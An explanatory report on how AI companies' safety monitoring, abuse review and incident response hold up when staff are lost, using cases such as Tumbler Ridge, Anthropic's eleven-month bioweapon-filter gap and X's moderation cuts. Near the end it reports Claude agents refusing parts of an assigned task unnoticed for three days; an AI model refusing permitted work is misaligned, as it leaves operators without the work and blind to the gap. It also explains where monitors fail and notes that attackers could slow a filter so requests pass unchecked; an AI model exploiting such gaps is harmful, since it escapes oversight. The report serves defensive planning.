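# Keeping AI Safety Monitoring and Incident Response Running Through Layoffs, Walkouts, Leadership Fights and Takeovers

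## How safety monitoring and incident response work, and what disruption takes away

Companies that offer AI models to the public do safety monitoring, which means watching a model's inputs, outputs and actions for misuse or dangerous behaviour. Abuse detection is the part of that work that looks for users who break the rules or the law. Incident response means noticing, containing, investigating and reporting a harmful event. Software does much of the watching, but people tune the software, read what it flags, and decide whether to ban an account or call the police. A company can lose many of those people within days through layoffs, a walkout, a fight over who runs the company, or a sale.

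How much a given loss matters depends on which steps need a person and what each step needs from the one before. NIST's *Incident Response*, a guidance page from the US standards agency, divides the handling of a computer security incident into detecting, responding and recovering, with preparation outside the cycle and lessons feeding back into it. NIST (2025) finalized that guidance in April 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page by the developer of the Claude models, divides the handling of misuse cases into finer stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Strengthen" means turning findings into better classifiers and policies. It is rarely urgent, so a short-handed team would probably drop it early, and the harm would appear only in later cases.

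### From a log entry to a call to the police

One real case, reported by NPR's Shannon Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, went through most of the chain. According to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had flagged and shut down the killer's account. The company and the people now suing it disagree about what happened inside OpenAI in between. Their dispute is about judgement and authority rather than a shortage of staff, so the case illustrates the steps but not the effects of a disruption.

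Monitoring and incident response start with logging. The service automatically records prompts, replies and account activity, but not every customer allows this. Many regulated businesses wanted zero data retention. Under this arrangement, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. An automated check can still read the text as it passes through, but a person who reviews the case later has much less information.

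The next component is the classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "malware request" or "harmless". Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect one kind of violation, with several running at once during a conversation. They must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or penalizing innocent users. Anthropic also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. To catch misuse that looks harmless message by message, the company summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries for the account as a whole. This method needs stored history, unlike a live classifier, which needs only the current conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency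 & content moderation* lists reports from users and outsiders alongside automated detection. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits that Bond describes.

A classifier's signal can trigger an automatic action. When a user seems to be generating spam or malware, Anthropic's system can steer the model's reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads along with the user's messages. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from replying at all. These actions don't require anyone to be on duty, but they do depend on the signal arriving. Engineers therefore decide in advance whether the service will let requests through (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed) when a safety check breaks.

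Human review is the first step in the chain that requires somebody to be at work. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation by looking at the surrounding exchange and at behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing the user's intent. The reviewer may find a violation or a risk of violence, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it. The reviewer needs the flag, the log, a written policy and permission to see user data, which OpenAI limits to secure systems. That permission is easy to forget when planning for absences, and a substitute from another department may know the policy but be unable to open the case. Flagged cases remain in a backlog until someone reviews them.

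Some cases cannot wait for office hours. An on-call rota is a schedule of who must answer urgent alerts at any hour, and escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority or knowledge. OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*, an undated job advert, describes a team that covers safety escalations around the clock in rotating shifts, including nights, weekends and holidays. Its analysts also act as "incident manager" when a case depends on a fine point of policy or law. Engineers often call the equivalent role incident commander, the person who directs a response and assigns tasks, whatever their normal rank. The person on call can follow a runbook, a set of written instructions, for known kinds of problem, but needs judgement for the rest. OpenAI asks applicants for at least five years of relevant experience, which suggests that it could not replace a lost shift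 quickly.

Containment means stopping the harm from continuing. For a misbehaving user, this usually means a ban, which OpenAI lets users appeal. OpenAI says it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), conceded that this had failed in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI banned the perpetrator's account in June 2025, but its system for spotting repeat offenders missed a second account, which the company found only after the perpetrator's name became public.

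Investigators work out what the user was doing, how far it went and who else is involved. OpenAI investigates only a limited subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, and its investigators rate the risk against structured criteria. Anthropic's investigators compare account activity with outside threat data and watch social media and hacker forums. This is specialist work that relies on the logs, the flag and the reviewer's reasons for escalating the case.

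The last step is to notify someone outside the company, and the right recipient depends on the harm. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews the reports and forwards them to police. It notifies police directly about threats of violence when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, California's AI safety law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

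O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's reviewers considered a police referral in June 2025 but found no credible and imminent planning, and that the company would refer the same account today under criteria it has since loosened. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was false and that the investigators and the legal department report to him. Outsiders may soon be able to judge part of this, since a California judge has ordered the conversations made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In both versions, the software had finished its part, and someone with authority had to decide whether to call the police.

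### Time to detect and time to contain

Two intervals measure the speed of the chain. Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful activity until the company notices it. Time to contain runs from then until the harm can no longer continue.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate time to contain. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Over the next ten days investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified victims and authorities. Containment therefore overlapped with investigation, and time to contain was short for the first accounts and perhaps as long as ten days for the last.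 Time to detect is unknown because Anthropic gives no start date. It reports only that the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms, which kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign.

At its peak the operation ran at several requests per second. Even at two per second, it could make more than 57,000 further requests while an alert waits eight hours for the morning shift. The main effect of losing staff is probably this kind of delay. Reviewing a case takes no longer than before, but the case has to wait for someone to read it, and then for someone with authority to respond.

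### A service can run without supervision

Engineers can quickly tell when a service fails or returns errors, because they count failed requests and slow responses, and customers complain within minutes. An unread safety alert produces no error, so if every reviewer went home, the model would keep answering, the classifiers would keep flagging, and a status page that tracks only errors would show no problem. To notice that nobody is reading the alerts, a company has to measure something else, such as the age of the oldest unread urgent alert.

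Keeping the service running can conflict with keeping it supervised. An engineer responsible for preventing outages has a reason to let a broken safety check fail open, so that requests go through unchecked, because failing closed blocks requests and looks like an outage to customers. The alternative to failing open or closed is a minimum service, limited to the functions that the remaining staff can supervise safely.

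Sometimes the AI company's customers are responsible for reading the alerts. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a business customer keep the activity data used for misuse detection in its own cloud storage. Alerts from the automated systems go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Help Net Security points out that the customer therefore has to provide the staff to review them. For those accounts, layoffs in the customer's security department could leave Claude unsupervised even when Anthropic is fully staffed.

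### What four disruptions remove

Safety monitoring and incident response depend on people, know-how, authority, and access and contracts (logins, encryption keys, cloud accounts and agreements with outside suppliers). The table shows how each kind of disruption typically affects them. Its entries are inferences from how such events usually unfold, since nobody has published measurements for AI companies.

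| Disruption | People | Know-how | Authority | Access and contracts | Notice | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Gone for good, often from several teams at once | Leaves with them unless they wrote it down | Mostly intact, with gaps where managers go | Leavers' logins end, often the same day; supplier contracts may end too | Weeks for management, little or none for staff | Months, until the company rehires or cuts the work |
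| Walkout | Absent but still employed | Out of reach until they return | Intact, in the hands of managers who may not know the tools | Logins still valid but unused | Days or weeks after a formal vote; none for a sudden protest | Hours to weeks |
| Leadership fight | Present at first; resignations may follow | Intact at first | In dispute | Intact, but unclear who may approve their use | Often none | Days to weeks |
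| Ownership change | Drift away over months | Erodes; the new owner's staff lack it | Passes to the new owner | Greatest loss: accounts, keys and contracts must all move | Weeks or months for a negotiated sale, little for a distressed one | Months or longer |

Managers know about a layoff weeks ahead, but they can hardly ask the people on the list to write runbooks for their own tasks without revealing the plan, so the notice is less useful than it looks. A strike vote, by contrast, gives everyone advance notice. *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (The News International, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorized a strike. The direct effect on safety monitoring would be small because the officers guard buildings rather than models. But they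 work for staffing agencies such as Allied Universal and Securitas, and an AI company that contracts out review work in the same way could face a walkout in a dispute to which it is not a party.

A leadership fight differs from the other disruptions because every position is still filled at first. OpenAI's in November 2023 lasted about five days. Routine review can continue during such a fight, but there may be no one with undisputed authority to make decisions that need senior approval, such as withdrawing a model.

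In ordinary turnover, one person leaves and the remaining colleagues cover the work, answer questions and train the replacement. Layoffs, walkouts, leadership fights and takeovers can remove those colleagues too. Engineers use the term truck factor for the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a system without anyone who understands it. Suppose four people understand a classifier, and each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four leave in the same year is one in ten thousand. If there is also a one-in-twenty chance that management closes the team, the chance of losing all four rises to about one in twenty, some five hundred times higher, although no individual has become much more likely to leave. These numbers are invented, but in general a truck factor that protects a system against separate resignations gives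 it little protection against a single decision that removes everyone.

Simultaneous departures also weaken several steps of the chain. If only reviewers leave, on-call staff can take some of their urgent cases, but if both groups shrink, the same few people have to handle flags and escalations while also giving investigators context.

### What companies publish about staffing

It is hard to estimate how many departures a real company could absorb because data is lacking. Anthropic lists the specialties on its Safeguards team (policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering) but doesn't say how many people work in each. OpenAI's two public descriptions of its enforcement work give no headcount either.

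The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked them about their incident response. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records "No information found" on serious-incident reporting frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though that search predates California's reporting duty. In its survey answer, OpenAI said that it has formal response plans, response leads and on-call rotations across functions, and that it can roll back a model worldwide, as it did when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave more specifics, reporting a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, at least one live emergency drill in the past year and the ability to restore an earlier model globally within 12 hours. Both accounts are self-reported, and neither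 company gave the number of people on call. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of nine companies completed the institute's next survey; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. Job adverts provide a little more information. OpenAI's advert for an analyst on the round-the-clock team lists pay of $189,000 to $210,000 plus equity, but not how many analysts share a shift.

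## Automated detection when fewer people maintain it

Most automated detection would keep running through the first night after a mass departure. This includes the live classifiers and the more powerful offline classifiers that Anthropic uses to look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. It also includes rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, and rules that suspend an account once its risk score passes a set level.

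Some suspensions that look automatic still depend on people. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft emails a customer once it has confirmed that abuse has reached a threshold. Unless the abuse is severe or repeated, the customer can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. The case would wait if nobody were there to read the explanation.

### How an unattended detector decays

Classifiers need regular updates because abusers change their methods. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks to distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The company used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause of Anthropic's safety policy that promises regular classifier updates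 based on monitoring, incident response, bug reports and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model on purpose. If the people who do this work leave, the classifier can still catch the kinds of abuse it was built to detect, but abusers it blocks have good reason to try other methods. No AI company seems to have published how quickly a classifier loses accuracy without updates, so any estimate of the rate is a guess.

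Thresholds also become outdated when models change. A classifier scores each conversation and flags those above a threshold. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations a day and flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If a new model writes longer and more technical answers, the share might rise to 0.3%, and reviewers would face 30,000 flags a day with no more abuse than before. Correcting this properly takes work. After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that its biology classifier was too quick to block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff rewrote the rules on allowed content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. A depleted team would be tempted to raise the threshold instead, which hides real cases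 along with the false ones. A model update can also lower scores, which may be harder to notice because people can mistake a drop in flags for a drop in abuse.

Detectors can also fail for administrative reasons. A detector may read the logs with a certificate that expires after a year, and lose access if nobody renews it. It may instead use an access token tied to one employee's account, so closing departing employees' accounts on the day of a layoff could cut it off. Alerts may also go unread in a former engineer's inbox while the mail system records them as delivered. These examples are inferences from how such systems work, not documented consequences of a layoff at an AI company.

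The evidence is better that a small configuration change can stop a check from running. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recounts that about 44 software tests had stopped running after someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that changes a program's behaviour without a new release. A colleague noticed the same day.

A much more serious gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's own risk report. About 50,000 people had access. A flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording flagged traffic or passing it to reviewers.

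Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind had become more likely. Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests a staff shortage, but a company with fewer people looking would probably have taken even longer to find the gap.

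### Failing open and failing closed

Some services let traffic go unchecked by design, not by mistake as happened with Anthropic's contractor traffic. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, stated as of October 2024 that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The reply carries the usual success code, and only an error message inside it shows that the text wasn't checked. A customer who wants to block unfiltered replies has to write code that looks for this message and discards the reply.

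Failing closed blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service receives 1,000 requests a second, one in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and the filter breaks for an hour. Failing open would let about 36 harmful requests through, while failing closed would stop them by refusing all 3.6 million requests. Few companies would refuse that many requests to block insults or mild violence. But if someone sought help with a biological weapon, a single success could matter more than the outage, so it makes sense to choose between failing open and failing closed separately for each kind of harm.

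Averages also understate the risk of failing open, because attacks don't happen at random. If the system lets requests through when its filter is slow, someone may find an input that slows the filter.

Staff losses make it riskier for a filter to fail closed (block requests when it breaks) or fail open (let them through). A tired engineer working alone may switch off a filter that fails closed to stop the complaints, while a filter that fails open may stay broken until someone happens to check it. One compromise is to let requests through, store them and scan them after the repair. The provider can then still ban abusive users, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given, and this method does not work for customers whose data the provider discards immediately.

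### Repair depends on access

Several well-documented technical failures at OpenAI and Anthropic show what detection and repair depend on. None is known to have resulted from staff loss.

According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the first began on 11 December 2024, when engineers rolled out a telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, to improve monitoring. OpenAI runs its services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across large groups of servers called clusters. The telemetry service sent the control planes, the parts that administer the clusters, far more requests than they could handle. A test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem. Programs also kept using stored copies of the addresses they needed to reach each other, which hid the damage long enough for the rollout to continue.

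Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. and engineers knew the cause by 3:16, but full recovery came only at 7:38, more than four hours later. It took that long largely because engineers needed the control plane to remove the faulty service, and the overload had locked them out of it. They shrank the clusters, blocked new administrative requests and added capacity to the control plane, all in parallel, until they regained enough control to delete the service. Some clusters then needed further manual work. A much smaller team would have received the same alerts and might have found the cause as quickly, but it would have had to try more of the remedies one after another.

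OpenAI promised "break-glass" access to the control plane, an emergency way in that works when the normal one fails. Six months later, it lacked a similar tool for reconnecting its GPU servers, the machines that run the models. At 11:36 p.m. on 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update restarted the network software on many of these servers and cut them off the network. Alerts went out immediately. According to OpenAI, errors peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Engineers began reinstalling the affected servers at 2:00 a.m. and had an automated recovery process in place at 6:49 a.m., but full recovery took until 3:00 p.m. on 10 June. OpenAI acknowledges that the lack of break-glass tools prolonged the outage.

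Two weeks later, a bad routing rule made most requests to one of the main API functions fail. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that engineers removed the rule and restored service after 13 minutes. They still had access to the system they had to fix. So when a company plans for sudden departures, the number of people who can use emergency access matters as much as the number who can read an alert.

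### Faults that produce no error

Anthropic's failures developed more slowly and were harder to notice. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse without making requests fail. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A load-balancing change then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A misconfiguration also corrupted some output from 25 August, and a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025).

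According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began complaining in early August, but the company found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It started investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, so the first fault ran for about three weeks before anyone was looking for it. The later faults confused the search because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. On 9 September, the company thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs (*Model output quality*, 2025).

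Something similar happened the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. One contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made Claude seem forgetful. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Anthropic's staff did not reproduce it at first, partly because two unrelated changes hid it in the versions they were using. The company has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

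In both episodes, Anthropic relied on customers to complain when they got bad answers. Users have no reason to report a broken abuse detector, because the people it fails to catch benefit from the failure and everyone else sees no difference. Anthropic took three weeks to start looking into a fault that users were complaining about, so it is less surprising that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months.

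### Checks on the detectors

Engineers can use a heartbeat to detect when a monitor has stopped working. The monitor sends a short signal to a separate program at a fixed interval, say every minute, and the program alerts someone if it receives nothing for five minutes. The monitor should send the signal only after reading and scoring new traffic, so that a problem such as an expired certificate stops the heartbeat too. A heartbeat sent by a simple timer can continue long after the monitor has lost access to the logs.

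A heartbeat would probably have missed the gap in Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the classifiers were running normally elsewhere. Engineers could have found it with a harmless test case, which is a request that the classifier should block but whose answer would be useless to an attacker. Antivirus scanners have long been tested in a similar way with the EICAR test file, a harmless piece of text that they are designed to detect as a virus. One test a day through the contractor platforms would have exposed the missing filter almost at once, provided that someone had put those platforms on the list. They might have been left out, because Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered them as a source of risk.

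The test can also cover the steps after the classifier. If the false case enters the review queue and triggers an urgent alert, the company can measure how long a person takes to acknowledge it. The test would fail if the alert went to someone who had left the company. Reviewers need a way to recognize the test afterwards, or it could end in a real ban or a report to the police.

Detecting a partial fault takes many more tests. If a fault affects a random 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did at first, the chance that *n* independent test requests all miss it is 0.992 to the power *n*. Getting that chance below 5% takes 373 requests. At the 16% peak, 18 would be enough. These figures assume that the fault visibly changes every answer it affects, which is more realistic for a missing filter than for a fault that makes replies slightly worse.

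Monitoring also has to survive the failure it is meant to report. A heartbeat receiver in the same cluster as the detector will fail when the cluster does, so engineers host it elsewhere, with separate logins and a separate way of reaching the person on call. During OpenAI's December 2024 outage, its alerts worked, but it lacked a separate route for repair. OpenAI has since promised to release bad changes deliberately to confirm that its systems detect and reverse them.

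All of these checks also need maintenance. The second system has certificates that expire and a contact list that goes out of date. It is much easier to build before people leave, because a team that has already lost half its members would be adding to its own workload.

### AI agents as responders

AI agents could in principle do some of the absent staff's work. They can read alerts at any hour, and a company that develops models has plenty of them. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie gave a mixed account of trying this. Palcuie works on reliability at Anthropic and uses Claude to investigate outages, often before opening a dashboard.

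Palcuie's best example is close to abuse detection. On New Year's Eve, with few staff on duty, a Claude model began returning server errors. Claude searched the logs and found the bug, which involved requests with exactly 22 images. It then found that about 200 accounts were sending these requests and belonged to a batch of about 4,000 similar accounts, most of them dormant. It told Palcuie to treat the problem as fraud. He admits that he would have filed an ordinary bug report and not called the account abuse team that night.

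Claude did worse at explaining causes. A common failure at Anthropic is the loss of a cache, which stores intermediate results so that servers don't have to repeat work. Losing it makes the load jump, and Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and the company needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He recognized the mistake because he had seen the same outage before, but an inexperienced substitute might well have followed Claude's advice. When asked whether Claude could take over the on-call rota, Palcuie said no, though he expects that this may change.

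Benchmarks of site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, mostly support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether a model can find every root cause of a server failure from saved records. A model scores zero for an attempt if it misses any cause, and it loses points for naming wrong ones. The best model scored 47% in May 2026. By late November, the leader on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* was GPT-5.6 Sol, at 56.2%.

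AI models have more trouble diagnosing incidents from vague reports. *ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) tested five leading models on 1,079 tasks in a simulated online shop. At medium difficulty, the best model found all the root causes in 25.3% of incidents. The figure fell to 10% when the only clue was a report such as "users are reporting site issues". Removing access to the source code lowered every model's score by 9 to 16 percentage points, so an agent needs access permissions just as a human substitute does. Some of the researchers work for Traversal, which sells AI tools for this job and has an interest in showing that a general-purpose model is not enough by itself.

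*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to an understaffed shift with many failures. It introduced about 60 faults into a running service over an hour, with around six active at a time, and gave the agent a turn every two minutes. Scores combined how well the agent grouped alerts, located faults and repaired them. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules with no language model came second at 33.5. In the main comparison, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Disruption to users ranged from 23% lower to 50% higher than with no intervention.

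These results probably understate what an AI company could do. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models on a budget of less than $8 a run, and each fault disappeared after four to twelve minutes, repaired or not. Under that time limit, OpenAI's engineers would have earned no credit for repair in December 2024. The leaderboard also includes no human team. The researchers note that leading agents fixed up to 78.5% of the problems on an earlier benchmark that introduces one fault at a time. But as faults accumulated in the newer test, the agents mostly wrote more reports. One went from about 4 reports per turn to more than 35, with little increase in repairs. That should worry a thinly staffed team, because somebody would have to read the reports.

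All of these benchmarks concern broken servers. Sorting abuse cases is a different skill, and apart from anecdotes like Palcuie's, there is little evidence of how well AI does it. For now, the safer uses are gathering evidence before a person arrives and summarizing a shift for the next one, which Palcuie calls the least complicated benefit. Even these uses depend on staff having written down what they know. Claude did well on New Year's Eve partly because Palcuie had given it a file explaining how a request moves through Anthropic's systems, and someone has to keep such files current. Palcuie also worries that engineers who only approve an agent's fixes will be out of practice when the agent can't solve a problem.

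If an AI company's responder runs on the model the company sells, it may also be unavailable when the service fails. Palcuie's conference biography includes the joke that he has to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down. In 2026 Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* noted that the availability of Claude Code had fallen to "one nine" over 60 days, meaning below 99%, or more than 14 hours of downtime. A backup could use another company's model, or a downloadable one on separate servers, as long as someone has already given it the right permissions and instructions. The people on call also need a runbook that they can follow without any model.

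An agent can also be running and still not do its job. Webull, an investment platform, summarizes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task. The human operators did not notice until a manual review three days later. An agent that replaces a missing reviewer therefore needs its own heartbeats and test cases, and a person who receives the alarm when it misses a heartbeat or fails a test.

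## Human review of abuse after staff cuts

Software can settle a case by itself when context doesn't matter, as with an exact copy of a known illegal image or an account that sends the same spam thousands of times. Other cases depend on the user's intent, so a person has to read them. For example, someone who asks how to track a phone without its owner noticing may be a worried parent or a stalker.

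People also decide some legal questions. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. According to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, assessors decide whether material meets the threshold for child sexual abuse, then record the severity and the age and sex of the youngest child. Once a person has classified an image, matching software can find copies of it, but the software can't match an image that an AI model has just made, because that image isn't in the database. Appeals also need a person, because the user is disputing a decision by the software or an earlier reviewer.

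### How a backlog forms

Suppose a service produces 10,000 flags a day and has 50 reviewers who can each handle 220 a day. (All numbers here are invented.) The team can clear 11,000 flags a day, so someone reads every flag. If the company lays off 30% of the reviewers, the remaining 35 can clear only 7,700. The backlog then grows by 2,300 a day and reaches 69,000 after 30 days. If the reviewers read flags in order of arrival, a threat of violence that comes in on day 30 waits about nine days while they clear the backlog.

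Even if everyone were rehired on day 30, clearing the backlog would take another 69 days. The restored team could review 11,000 flags a day, but 10,000 of those would be new, leaving 1,000 from the backlog.

A much smaller cut can also make the backlog grow. The original team of 50 reviewers was using 91% of its capacity. Losing five reduces capacity to 9,900 flags a day, slightly fewer than come in. Losing four reduces it to 10,120, so the team still keeps up on an average day, but its spare capacity falls from 1,000 flags a day to 120. If a bad day leaves 3,000 flags unread, the full team catches up in three days. The team of 46 needs 25 days, and there has probably been another bad day by then. A manager could cut 8% of the reviewers, see no change for weeks, and conclude that the team had been too large.

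Reviewers can try to work faster. A reviewer who handles 220 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks has about 2 minutes 10 seconds for each. To clear 10,000 flags in the same day, 35 reviewers would have to finish each case in about 1 minute 40 seconds. They would probably make more mistakes, and users they wrongly banned would appeal, which would put those cases back in the queue.

The usual remedy is to sort flags by severity and read the worst first. If 500 of the 10,000 daily flags are urgent, the 35 reviewers can read all of those the same day, instead of after nine days, and have time for 7,200 of the other 9,500. The backlog still grows by 2,300 a day, and about a quarter of the routine cases go unread for as long as the shortage lasts.

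Sorting by severity also relies on software to estimate how serious each case is before anyone reads it. If the software files 5% of urgent cases as routine, it misfiles 25 a day, and about six of those go unread, or roughly 180 a month. A fully staffed team would still have found them, a little late. Reports about a harasser who sends a hundred mildly abusive messages may also never reach the top of the queue. When there are more urgent cases than the team can read, sorting by severity doesn't help the team choose among them.

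### X after the 2022 takeover

No AI company appears to have published review times from before and after a layoff. The best public figures come from the social network Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in late October 2022 and later renamed X. In June 2023 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, legally required the company to answer questions about hate speech and about its trust and safety staff, who write and enforce rules against abuse. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) summarizes the answers.

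| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Most of the people who reviewed posts at X were contractors, and most of the contractors stayed. X lost about 13% of its moderators, counting both employees and contractors, but 80% of its safety engineers. The headline figure of 30% is therefore too high for reviewers and too low for the people who could maintain their tools.

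X also reported how long it took to respond to user reports of hateful conduct. The median rose 20% for public posts, from 10 to 12 hours, and 75% for direct messages, from 16 to 28 hours. X gave no figure for the slowest responses. The delay matters more for direct messages because X had no automated tools to detect hate in them and relied entirely on user reports. It identified 18 hateful direct messages in the 16 months covered by its answers.

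In eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant says only that the reduction in staff "coincided with" slower responses, not that it caused them. She also points out that Twitter had let thousands of banned users back at about the same time. X counted 6,103 reinstated accounts, which eSafety takes to be the Australian total, and 194 of those had been banned for hateful conduct. X said that it assessed the risk of all reinstated accounts but gave them no extra scrutiny afterwards.

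Some of the slowdown could have happened without layoffs, because the number of reports also went up, and more abuse would slow down a team of any size. In figures that eSafety describes as Australian, X received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and about 830,000 in the seven months after it. If the totals cover the whole of each period, reports rose from roughly 3,100 a day to 3,800, or by 23%.

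X also changed its rules, labeling some hateful posts and showing them to fewer people when it might once have removed them. Reviewers then had to choose between a label and a removal, so the two response times may not measure quite the same work. But reviewers upheld nearly the same small share of reports in both periods (0.86% before and 0.75% after), and eSafety saw no significant difference in how X treated them. A drastic change in how reviewers applied the rules would probably have moved that share more.

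Staff numbers alone also don't easily explain the gap between posts and direct messages, since the same cuts affected both. A short-handed team may have put public posts first because more people see them, which would be a form of sorting by severity that left private abuse to wait. X's answers don't show whether this happened.

All of these figures come from X, and eSafety found that several of the answers X had given by the deadline were incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant. X later supplied more information, but eSafety still ruled that it had failed to comply. X had little reason to exaggerate its delays, so if the response times are wrong, the real ones are more likely to be longer than shorter. The cuts probably contributed to the delays, but nobody outside X can say how much. Monthly figures would help much more than one number for each period, because they would show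 whether responses slowed just after the layoffs or just after the reinstatements.

This is also hard to apply to AI companies. The target of abuse on a social network usually sees it and can report it, but in a private conversation with a chatbot, the only person who sees the harmful answer may be the person who asked for it. An AI company's reviewers therefore depend far more on automated flags, and measuring response time to user reports would miss most of their work.

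### The Grok image crisis

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, falls between the two cases because it has a public account on X. Users can ask the account to make or alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, when xAI owned X, Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. Many people used it to undress women and children in photographs. SpaceX has since bought xAI.

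Published estimates of how many sexualized images Grok produced conflict. The most fully described estimate is in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced for X between 29 December and 8 January. They classed 65% as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million images, or an average of 190 a minute for 11 days. In 101 of the sampled images the person appeared to be a child, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

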